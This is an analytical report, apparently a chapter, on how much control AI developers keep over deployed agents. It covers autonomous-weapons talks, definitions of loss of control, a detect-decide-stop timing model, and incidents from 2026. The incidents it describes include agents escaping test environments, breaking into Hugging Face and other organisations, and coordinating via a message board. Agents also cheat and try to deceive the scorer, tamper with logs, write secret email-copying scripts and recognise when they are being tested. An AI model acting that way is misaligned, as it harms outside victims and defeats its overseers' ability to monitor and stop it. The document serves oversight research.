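Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for their five-yearly review conference. A group of government experts had prepared a list of "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

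Anews reports that the expert group will have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The instrument could become a binding protocol, but governments have not promised that. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the conference's outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted a completed treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one, as 163 states had urged in a UN committee resolution the month before.

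Nakamitsu's description is fair in that governments moved from discussing the subject to drafting a text, but the hardest choices remain. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people directly. A ban on unpredictable weapons would match Scharre's requirement that operators can foresee what a weapon will do, but governments would have to agree on how much testing is enough to show this. They would also have to decide whether a crew is in control when it has one minute to decide and habitually trusts its software.

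The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a binding text in 2028, as it could in 2026. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join. An instrument under this convention would cover only conventional weapons, so the role of AI in nuclear command would be left to national policy and to statements such as the one Biden and Xi made in Lima.

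## What control a developer keeps over a deployed AI system

A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind governments, but governments get most of their AI models from companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose 40 members the UN General Assembly appointed, reports that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it may be able to do very little once it has given a copy to an army or published the model for anyone to download.

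### Three definitions of loss of control

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control for AI agents that a developer uses internally. Under this definition, people lose control when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to the company's code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment in time to prevent serious harm.

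Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, grades loss of control on two scales in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). The first measures how severe the harm is and how many people it affects, and the second measures how hard the harm is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and falls below the economic threshold the US government uses for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that is difficult to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

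The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the broadest definition of loss of control. Under the definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), people have lost control of an AI system that acts on its own once they have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt it.

The table applies the definitions to five invented events.

| Event | Carlucci and colleagues | Stix and colleagues | UN panel |
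|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes test data, and staff stop it and restore the data within an hour | No | Deviation | No |
| An agent alters its developer's monitoring software for weeks, and staff can't tell which changes are safe | Yes, if they could not prevent serious harm in time | Deviation, unless great damage follows | Yes, if they cannot reliably constrain it |
| An agent spreads through foreign hospitals and does billions of dollars of damage before engineers contain it | Outside the definition, unless it began inside the developer | Bounded | Yes, until they contain it |
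| An AI system causes human extinction | Outside the definition, unless it began inside the developer | Strict | Yes |
| A criminal runs a published model, which does what he says | No | Probably not | No |

Apollo's grades help a government judge how large a response an event needs, but they depend on the outcome, so luck can lower them. If an agent gained the ability to shut down a power grid and a technician happened to unplug its computer, the event would be graded a deviation at most. Carlucci and colleagues' definition handles such near misses better because it depends on whether people could reliably have stopped the agent. The UN panel's definition does too, but it sets no time limit, so it is unclear whether people who need a day to stop an agent have control of it.

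Other definitions of loss of control differ over whether people can regain it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote two influential ones in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. The European Union's code of practice defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report's definition covers only AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", which would probably exclude the hospital case. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues also separate active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the people in charge, from passive loss, in which people stop supervising it properly, so a developer could lose control of an agent that has never resisted an instruction.

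The criminal in the last row controls the model, but its developer does not. All three definitions are about whether the responsible people, or humans in general, can control a system, so they do not cover how much control the developer keeps.

### Stopping an agent in time

A stop command is useful only if it takes effect before the harm becomes irreversible. Suppose an agent starts a harmful action at time zero. Staff need a time *D* to detect it, then *C* to decide what to do and *S* to stop it. If the harm becomes irreversible at time *H*, the developer has control of that action only if

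*D* + *C* + *S* < *H*

Suppose, for example, that an agent starts copying 400 gigabytes of confidential research to an outside server at 10 gigabytes a minute. The company could tolerate losing part of the research but not all of it, so *H* is 40 minutes. The monitoring system reports the transfer after 30 minutes, the same delay OpenAI has described in reviewing its internal coding agents. An analyst takes 20 minutes to read the alert and decide, and shutting the agent down takes two minutes.

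| Arrangement (illustrative figures, in minutes) | Detect | Decide | Stop | Total | Irreversible at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary working day | 30 | 20 | 2 | 52 | 40 | 12 minutes late |
| Instant stop button | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 10 minutes late |
| Outgoing data limited to half speed | 30 | 20 | 2 | 52 | 80 | 28 minutes to spare |
| Half speed, at night with fewer staff | 30 | 90 | 2 | 122 | 80 | 42 minutes late |
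| Software pauses large transfers at once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 39 minutes to spare |

A perfect stop button would hardly help this company, because most of the delay comes before anyone presses it. Slowing data transfers gives staff enough time to respond by day but not at night. The automatic pause works at any hour, but it also interrupts legitimate transfers, so staff will be tempted to relax it.

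Some actions leave almost no time to respond. If an agent posts a password on a public website, even excellent monitoring will catch it too late. The developer has to deny the agent that ability beforehand or require a person to approve the action.

Response times also vary between incidents. If staff have a 95 per cent chance of responding in time to each incident, independent of the others, they have only about a 36 per cent chance of responding in time to every one of 20 incidents.

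The condition can stop holding as models improve. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can understand, monitor and interrupt. They note that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, since the safeguards may have had some margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. In the example, the half-speed limit leaves a margin of 28 minutes by day. An agent that learned to compress the files to half their size would need only 40 minutes, which would eliminate the margin even if nobody had changed the safeguards.

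### How far each means of control reaches

A developer has six main means of control. Training shapes what a model tends to do, permissions determine which files, tools and networks it can use, and contract terms forbid certain uses. Monitoring shortens the time to detect a problem. Withdrawing access stops the model, and rollback restores an earlier version of the model or of whatever it changed. Rollback lengthens *H*, because damage that staff can still undo is not yet irreversible.

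The value of these controls depends on who runs the model. The last column of the next table covers a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public, so anyone with suitable computers can run it.

| Means | Internal use | Online service run by the developer | Copy inside a customer's or military's systems | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Works, imperfectly | Works, imperfectly | Lasts unless the customer retrains the model | Lasts until someone removes it |
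| Permissions | Developer sets them | Developer and customer each set some | Customer sets them | User sets them |
| Monitoring | Can cover nearly everything | Covers requests and replies, but not all their effects | Only what the customer shares | None |
| Withdrawal of access | Yes | Yes | Only with the customer's help | No |
| Rollback | Model and most internal changes | Model, but not what it did for customers | Customer must install the old version | Developer can publish a new version but not recall the old one |
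| Contract terms | Staff rules | Developer can close the account | Courts, or refusal to supply more | A licence, hard to enforce |

The developer has the authority and the ability to act inside the company. Carlucci and colleagues assume a typical set of safeguards, drawn mainly from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published. These include limits on outgoing data, logs of what agents do, human approval for commands outside an approved list, and human review of agents' code before it goes into shared software.

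With an online service, the developer can still close an account or replace the model for everyone at once. But the customer decides what else to connect to the model, and outsiders may also gain influence over it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that when attackers hid instructions in documents and code that widely used coding agents read, the agents ran malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. The developer and the customer may not know whose instructions such an agent is following.

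A customer that runs its own copy of an AI system also controls the logs and the means of shutting it down, so the developer may never learn of a problem. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the tools and permissions its task requires, and checking whether a failure could spread to connected systems. They focus on these external limits because researchers still understand too little about how a model's abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. Their advice is sensible, but it is mainly useful to the customer in this case, because the customer runs the system.

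A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all its remaining control. The UN panel points out that the developer can no longer revoke access, monitor use or intervene against misuse, and that others can weaken or remove the model's safeguards by training it further. But the panel counts independence from the developer as an advantage for a country that depends on foreign technology, because sensitive data can stay in the country and no foreign company can cut off access to the model.

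### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, arguing that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that fire without human involvement and that the law did not yet adequately address the surveillance that AI makes possible. After President Trump told federal agencies at the end of February to stop using the company's products and the Pentagon moved to label it a risk to the military supply chain, Anthropic sued.

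Officials also feared that the company could disable or alter its models during a war. Anthropic replied in court papers that it could do neither once the military was running them on its own systems. If so, the contract gave Anthropic some authority over how the military used the models but no way to enforce it. Anthropic's main leverage was to stop supplying models, which would not by itself disable copies already in use.

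The military had a reasonable interest in keeping its supplier from having a remote stop button. The button would give the supplier negative control but weaken the military's positive control, since a contractor or a hacker could switch off a system in battle. Pakistan declined American locks for its nuclear weapons out of a similar fear.

Both sides also had reasonable arguments about who should set the limits. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight, and American law and Pentagon rules already restrict those forces. But a developer may know more about where its model fails, and a use can be lawful only because legislators have not yet considered it.

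A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, thinks the larger problem is poor testing. In the Cipher Brief opinion article *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, he proposes that developers and the military jointly test models under the conditions of a particular mission. The military would then approve a model for specific uses rather than declare it safe in general. Dangerous tasks would go to narrow, tested programs, and a general model might only coordinate the work.

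This would address Anthropic's worry about unreliable weapons better than a contract clause could, because the people running the system would enforce the limit themselves. It would do little about surveillance. A more accurate system for watching a whole population would strengthen Anthropic's objection, although the article argues that high-quality AI is the safest AI.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

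A developer should have the most control over AI systems it uses internally, so weaknesses there are especially telling. Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to reconstruct a typical AI company in which an agent writes code for the company's own software. They applied three methods to it, including the hazard analysis that Leveson's group developed from STAMP.

They first listed who or what is supposed to control the agent and found 15 controllers: five AI systems, four pieces of security infrastructure and six human roles. For each control, they checked whether a named person or team was in charge and had a way to learn whether it was working.

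The public documents describe the technical safeguards in some detail but give much less information about who is responsible for them. They do not name anyone to maintain the access policy, assess catastrophic risks, report incidents, or pause and restrict the agent. They name an executive who may temporarily widen a model's internal use before a full audit, but no one who may narrow it. The companies may have assigned these jobs privately, but outsiders cannot check, even though a California law, SB 53, already requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and report on them.

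The researchers then apply Leveson's hazard analysis. In their example, an order to shut down the agent arrives after the agent has done harm. Staff might recognise the danger but have to wait for approval, or the warning might sit in a queue. In both cases, the order could come too late even if the people and equipment work as designed.

Their last method looks for ways in which ordinary work can weaken a well-designed system. It produced four patterns.

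1. Safeguards loosen together. Staff grant exceptions, delete alerts that have never caught anything and review more code in the same number of hours. Each change makes sense, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster.
2. The company installs a more capable model overnight, while its monitoring is still set up for the old one.
3. The agent's code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard against which staff judge its later work. If it makes a consistent mistake, the tests may contain the same mistake.
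4. The agent explains its code to the reviewer, who then checks whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging it afresh.

The first pattern can do great damage even if no safeguard fails completely. Suppose four independent checks each catch 90 per cent of dangerous changes, so that one in 10,000 gets past all four. If each check instead catches only 70 per cent, 81 in 10,000 get through. A manager who looked at only one check would see its miss rate triple, while the rate at which dangerous changes got past all four had risen 81-fold.

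Most of these hazards come from the organisation. Making the model better behaved would not give reviewers more time or settle who may restrict its use. The third pattern depends partly on the model, because it requires a consistent mistake that spreads, and the second becomes dangerous when the model's ability jumps suddenly. But the company decides whether to write independent tests and whether to install a new model before the monitoring is ready.

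The study shows that these hazards are possible, but not how common they are. The researchers had no records from inside a company and worked from descriptions of how people are supposed to do their jobs. They accept that other analysts might draw the system differently, and they used language models to suggest some of the hazards. The method also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job well, so it would miss an agent that deliberately evaded the safeguards, and tests of the model are still needed to catch one.

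The researchers want developers to record how long staff take to act on alerts, how much agent-written code each reviewer handles, and how many exceptions to the rules are in force, to find out whether safeguards are weakening. Developers would publish summaries and give the full figures to an auditor in confidence, since details of the gaps would help an attacker. This is a good compromise, and a government could do something similar with reports of false nuclear alarms. The auditor would need figures from several dates, because a single inspection cannot reveal a gradual decline.

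### Normal AI accidents

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018). He argued that even AI systems built for narrow tasks are often opaque, so operators cannot foresee every way these systems will interact with others. The systems are also closely networked, so an error can spread before anyone detects it. Competition pushes organisations to adopt them quickly and to use them where there is little time to intervene. Maas concluded that large, cascading errors are inevitable and that regulators should plan for them when deciding how organisations may use AI.

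Stix and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about more advanced systems. They argue that even if researchers learned to make AI systems share human goals, ordinary malfunctions would still happen occasionally, so society would need emergency plans and limits on what the systems can access.

Maas's claim that accidents are inevitable has the same weakness as Perrow's, because it gives no estimate of how often they will happen. It is also stronger for some uses of AI than for others. A model that drafts a letter for a person to read is loosely coupled to the world, since the person can throw the letter away. The same model is tightly coupled if it runs overnight with permission to change a company's software. A developer can often loosen the coupling by requiring approval or slowing the agent down, and its deadlines come mostly from customers and competitors rather than an enemy's missiles.

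### How AI models differ from nuclear weapons

The nuclear record is an imperfect guide to AI, partly because software is easy to copy. A bomb requires scarce material, and a government can count and guard its bombs. Someone with access to a model's weights can copy them, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there. Physical custody, Truman's first method of control, is therefore much less effective for AI. Copies also share the same flaws, as Scharre's drones would.

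Software is also much easier to change. The Pentagon took decades to fit coded locks to nuclear weapons, but a developer can correct every copy of an AI system it hosts within hours, or return to the previous version. However, an update can also introduce a new fault into all of those copies at once, and it does not reach copies that other people run.

Developers' largest advantage is that they can test AI far more often. Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war are only enough to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a yearly risk above about 3.8 per cent. A developer could run 3,000 independent trials of an agent in a day and, if none went wrong, rule out a failure rate above 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, at least under the conditions of the trials.

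Real conditions may differ from those trials, and the UN panel warns that leading models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only in tests could pass all 3,000 trials. Trials of one version are also weaker evidence about the next. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a service that handled a million tasks a day would still fail at about 1,000 of them.

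Most of those failures would probably be small, so developers could learn from real mistakes, which nuclear commanders can't risk making. But developers can learn only from the failures they hear about. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Companies would have to share incident reports, as airline pilots have done since the 1970s, but a company that fears lawsuits or embarrassment has the same reasons to keep quiet that Sagan found in the armed forces.

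## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about developers' control

AI companies published incident reports in 2026, but in several cases only after outsiders had found the incidents. The reports describe agents that left their test environments, entered other organisations' computers or prepared something nobody had asked for. Most of the known cases involve OpenAI, and four involve Anthropic.

| Incident | Date in 2026 | How it came to light | Delay |
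|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 takes over an outsider's computer | January | Anthropic found it in August, after a first search had missed it | About 7 months |
| Three other Anthropic models reach real organisations | From April | Anthropic searched old records in July | Up to about 3 months |
| An OpenAI agent reaches Australian Medicare data | June | OpenAI reportedly told the Australian government in September | About 3 months |
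| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face noticed, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | 9 days from the first break-in |
| An OpenAI agent leaves its training environment | 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring | Minutes to detect, two more hours to stop |
| An OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy email secretly | 17 October | OpenAI's monitoring | 32 days until disclosure |

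### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, using a test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to attack assigned targets inside a closed environment. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that it never planned to release.

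OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that agents left the environment through flaws in an internal service that supplies software packages. The agents then found login details that other people had exposed online, used them to enter Hugging Face's systems, and copied private data and code.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs begin leaving each other messages through the service, and some reach the internet. An OpenAI team sees some of this |
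| 26 June | Agents take administrator control of the service |
| 27 June | Monitoring raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The service fails. Staff discover the takeover and shut the service down |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
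| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it stops the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family, which it had overlooked |

OpenAI detected the activity early enough to stop it but made the wrong decision. The alert came on 27 June, a day after the takeover and two weeks before the break-in. Staff knew that agents were using the service to pass messages and reach other systems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), a report on a lawsuit by the state of California, OpenAI interpreted the activity as part of the evaluation. That is an easy mistake to make in a test of hacking, where signs of hacking are expected. It was the reverse of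 the 1979 error at NORAD, where screens showed a test as an attack.

In early July the staff repaired the flaws they knew about and withdrew the agents' login details. But the managers in charge of incident response did not realise how much the agents were communicating, so they let testing resume after two days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

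Nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in while it was happening. Hugging Face noticed it and cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's findings. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

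OpenAI found the answer partly by luck. The alert of 19 July was about other agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI says that activity played no part in the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, so they would probably have made the connection eventually, but OpenAI's safeguards had not been monitoring for it.

OpenAI could undo much of what happened on its own computers. Its staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, and rebuilt the affected systems. Hugging Face replaced the stolen login details. Neither company could undo the copying of private data. However, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* says the agents reached only five datasets of customer content, apparently related to the tests. California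 says the repairs took Hugging Face's security team two weeks.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days spent examining the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used the improvised message board. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept cheated answers, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors saw.

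The investigation was useful but narrow. OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), while the web version of the investigators' report starts it on 26 June. With either start date, the investigators studied what the agents did, not the decision people made to let the test continue on 27 June.

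### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Someone had connected the test environments of Anthropic's agents to the internet by mistake, so the agents could get online without escaping. They had been told to attack fictional targets but reached real ones. According to Hindustan Times, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real business with a name similar to its target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed.

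Anthropic found these three cases when it searched 141,000 records of past test runs. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the company relied on an AI agent for the search, which missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found the fourth case in that set in August, while collecting records to share with METR.

The fourth case, from January, is the clearest failure of a stop command in the record. Claude Opus 4.6 was taking part in a "capture the flag" exercise, a security contest in which the player has to break into a target computer. It accidentally made the target unreachable. The model recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but the abort command failed because of another configuration error. It then gained administrator access to an outsider's machine, collected more login details and changed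 settings. It stopped only when it had used up its allowance of text, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the incident for seven months.

Anthropic has notified the affected organisations. It called the incidents serious and more severe than any it had reported before, but denied that they were a new kind of misalignment, meaning conduct that departs from what a developer intended. That description is reasonable, because the models were pursuing the tasks they had been given. The company's knowledge of such incidents is less reassuring, because a search designed to find every case had missed one.

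### What outsiders found

In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI agents had left about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. ITPro reports that Reuters then identified ten more websites, including a teacher's chemistry site, where agents had left messages for each other. The agents' instructions did not allow these posts. The posts were closer to spam than to hacking, and a site's owner could delete them.

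The Australian cases were more serious. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes researchers' findings of undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites. Denar's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, a Macedonian retelling of a magazine article, says that in June an OpenAI agent allegedly accessed non-public data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered a forensic investigation into whether other government systems were affected. Deleting the agent's copy would not show who else had seen the data, so an investigation is about the only remedy available.

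In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. According to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), the company rated two of them critical but had taken months to find or disclose them. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about agent activity by 26 September.

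The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw related behaviour in its own trials, where ten of 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions. Hindustan Times reports 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models used social engineering, which means deceiving people to obtain information or access. If the runs were independent and alike, ten in 122 would be consistent with a true rate of about 4 to 15 per cent. That rate cannot be applied to ordinary use, but the result suggests that the problem is wider than one company's faulty test environment.

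### Two cases that monitoring caught

OpenAI had tightened its security by then, but on 20 September an agent in a training run left its environment and used an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's account of California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically. It continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. Nearly all of the delay came after detection, whereas in July the longest delay had been in detecting the problem.

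KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. During a training run on 17 October, an internal research model had to write a document about health and fitness priorities. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, software replaces it with a summary. The summary here was accurate, but the agent began looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. It then prepared scripts to send secret copies of outgoing email to an outside address, and in its reasoning it labelled the recipient "attacker".

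The agent checked the original task and found that it had nothing to do with email, but treated the mismatch as a quirk of the test. It never delivered the document. The scripts did not run and no email left the system, so there was nothing to reverse. OpenAI's automatic monitoring found the case and eight similar ones in the same run.

OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training data meant to teach models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. It removed one such dataset, but models trained without it had shown similar behaviour. A developer that does not know the cause can still block the action, for example by denying email access to an agent that writes documents, but it cannot be confident that the next model will not do something similar.

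### Accidents, routines, staff and agents

Most of these incidents combine several causes, as the nuclear ones did.

| Cause | Examples |
|---|---|
| Accident | Tasks that became impossible, test environments connected to the internet by mistake, an abort command that did not work |
| Routine operation | Training that rewarded cheating, a run that continued for two hours after detection |
| Error by staff or contractors | The advice of 27 June not to stop the test, one shared set of login details for many test runs, Anthropic's incomplete search |
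| The agent's own conduct | The message board, attempts to deceive the scorer, scripts to copy email |

Impossible tasks contributed a great deal to the incident at OpenAI. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The test's creators have said that some tasks may be impossible, and OpenAI's research model had been trained to persist. An agent that rarely gives up will predictably try something else when it cannot do a task, though OpenAI calls the incident the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

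Training is a routine operation, like a scheduled missile test or a patrol. In one run, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's later review found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both increased during training. The training procedure was working normally when it produced this behaviour, which nobody had ordered.

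Some of the staff errors had deeper causes. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation, reports that employees had warned executives and the board about weak security for years. Reuters' sources say researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change. OpenAI says it periodically reviews the security of its internal tools. If the sources are right, blaming whoever was on call on 27 June would make that person a moral crumple zone.

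An agent that finds an unapproved way to finish its task resembles a subordinate who improvises. The Soviet deputies who shot down the U-2 over Cuba thought their commander would have approved. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This fits the search for answers quite well, but not the attempts to deceive the scorer, which would have been pointless if the agents had treated cheating as allowed in their written reasoning. At least one agent described the other agents' activity as malicious and did not take part.

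None of the usual causes explains the email scripts. Nothing had broken, the summary was correct, no staff member had given a bad instruction, and the scripts did not help with the assigned task. The agent's behaviour came from its training in a way its developer could not fully explain. Military organisations have no close equivalent, since even a disobedient officer usually has a reason that others can recognise afterwards.

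The Hugging Face case also bears on Scharre's worry that identical machines will all make the same mistake. According to California's complaint, nearly 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board took part in the attack. They ran on only two models and shared tools and stolen login details, so the rest could quickly use what one agent discovered. Copies of a model do not all behave alike, but separate test environments gave little protection once the agents could communicate.

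### Loss of control or failed tests

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls these events significant losses of control. He points out that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, Hindustan Times reports. The strongest evidence for his view is that the victim ended the July attack, outside researchers exposed the wiki posts, and the worst of the later cases went unnoticed or undisclosed for months.

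On the other reading, these were failures of testing. The models ran without the safeguards in customers' versions because the tests were meant to measure dangerous abilities. OpenAI says its production settings made the models more than a hundred times less prone to attack outside systems during ExploitGym, and that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The company investigated, published a long report and stopped using the model. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri complained that California was singling out the company over a problem every major laboratory has found.

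He has a point that other developers have this problem too. Apart from Anthropic's cases, researchers working with an Alibaba model reported in December 2025 that agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open unauthorised connections. But the fact that laboratories share a problem doesn't show that it is under control. The figures on production safeguards are also preliminary and come from OpenAI itself.

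Under the UN panel's definition, OpenAI lost control of its agents in July, because it could not reliably constrain them. On Apollo Research's scale, the attack would probably count only as a deviation, since Hugging Face contained it fairly quickly and the known damage was limited. OpenAI had the authority and the ability to shut its models down throughout, but it lacked timely knowledge, and when it did have a warning, on 27 June, it showed poor judgement in not acting on it.

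Calling the incidents test failures also understates them, because a test's boundary protects everyone outside it. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and its users' data were not any safer just because the agents came from an evaluation.

### What the counts can show

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had admitted to more than 80. As IBTimes UK notes, this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. By these figures, outsiders could read about only a third of the incidents. They also cannot calculate a failure rate, because they don't know how many runs there were or how many of those could have reached the internet.

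Anthropic's search found three cases in 141,000 records, or one in 47,000. Runs without an internet connection could not have reached a real company, so the rate should be calculated only from runs that had one. There were probably far fewer of those, so the rate among them was probably much higher.

Counts of incidents among the public are even weaker evidence. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, collects cases that users describe in online posts. Hindustan Times quotes the centre's figure of 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. If both figures cover 30 days, the totals are about 339 and 315 reports. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 24, even if every post was accurate. News of the attack on Hugging Face during part of the later period may also have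 prompted people to post about odd behaviour they would otherwise have ignored. The count would also rise if more people were using agents.

Detection seems to have improved from days in July to minutes in September, but the comparison is biased because it leaves out incidents not yet discovered. If monitoring caught half of all incidents within a day and the rest came to light only after six months, every known incident from the last two months would have been caught within a day. The short delays of September and October are real, but slower discoveries from those months may still come, as January's did in August.

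### The pauses and the shelved release

Developers stopped some work several times in 2026. In July OpenAI took down an unreleased internal model for further testing, according to the newsletter thezvi. In August it disclosed that it had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and was holding back a larger training run. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was slowing down because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to thezvi. Anthropic suspended some cyber tests after its incidents and later resumed testing under new rules.

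On 25 September, five days after the agent had left its training run, OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. That month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assignments.

The September pause has almost certainly ended. Infobae reports that, according to California, it lasted only five days and work had resumed by 1 October. OpenAI's disclosure supports this to some extent, since the email scripts came from a training run on 17 October. That run may not have involved one of the most advanced models, however. The company had said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Five days might be enough to install an automatic stop for runs like the one of 20 September, but it is a short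 time to test one.

The pauses show that a developer can halt its own work, which is stronger control than most nuclear commanders had over a patrol or an exercise. Shelving a finished model is also expensive, so it is better evidence of caution than a promise. But all these decisions were voluntary, and the executives who ordered a pause could also end it. Inc. Russia reports uncertainty about when a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, will appear. OpenAI has not confirmed that any delay is connected with the incidents.

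### Duties to report

OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework on 16 September. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that it was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. The framework is OpenAI's own, so the company decides which cases to publish.

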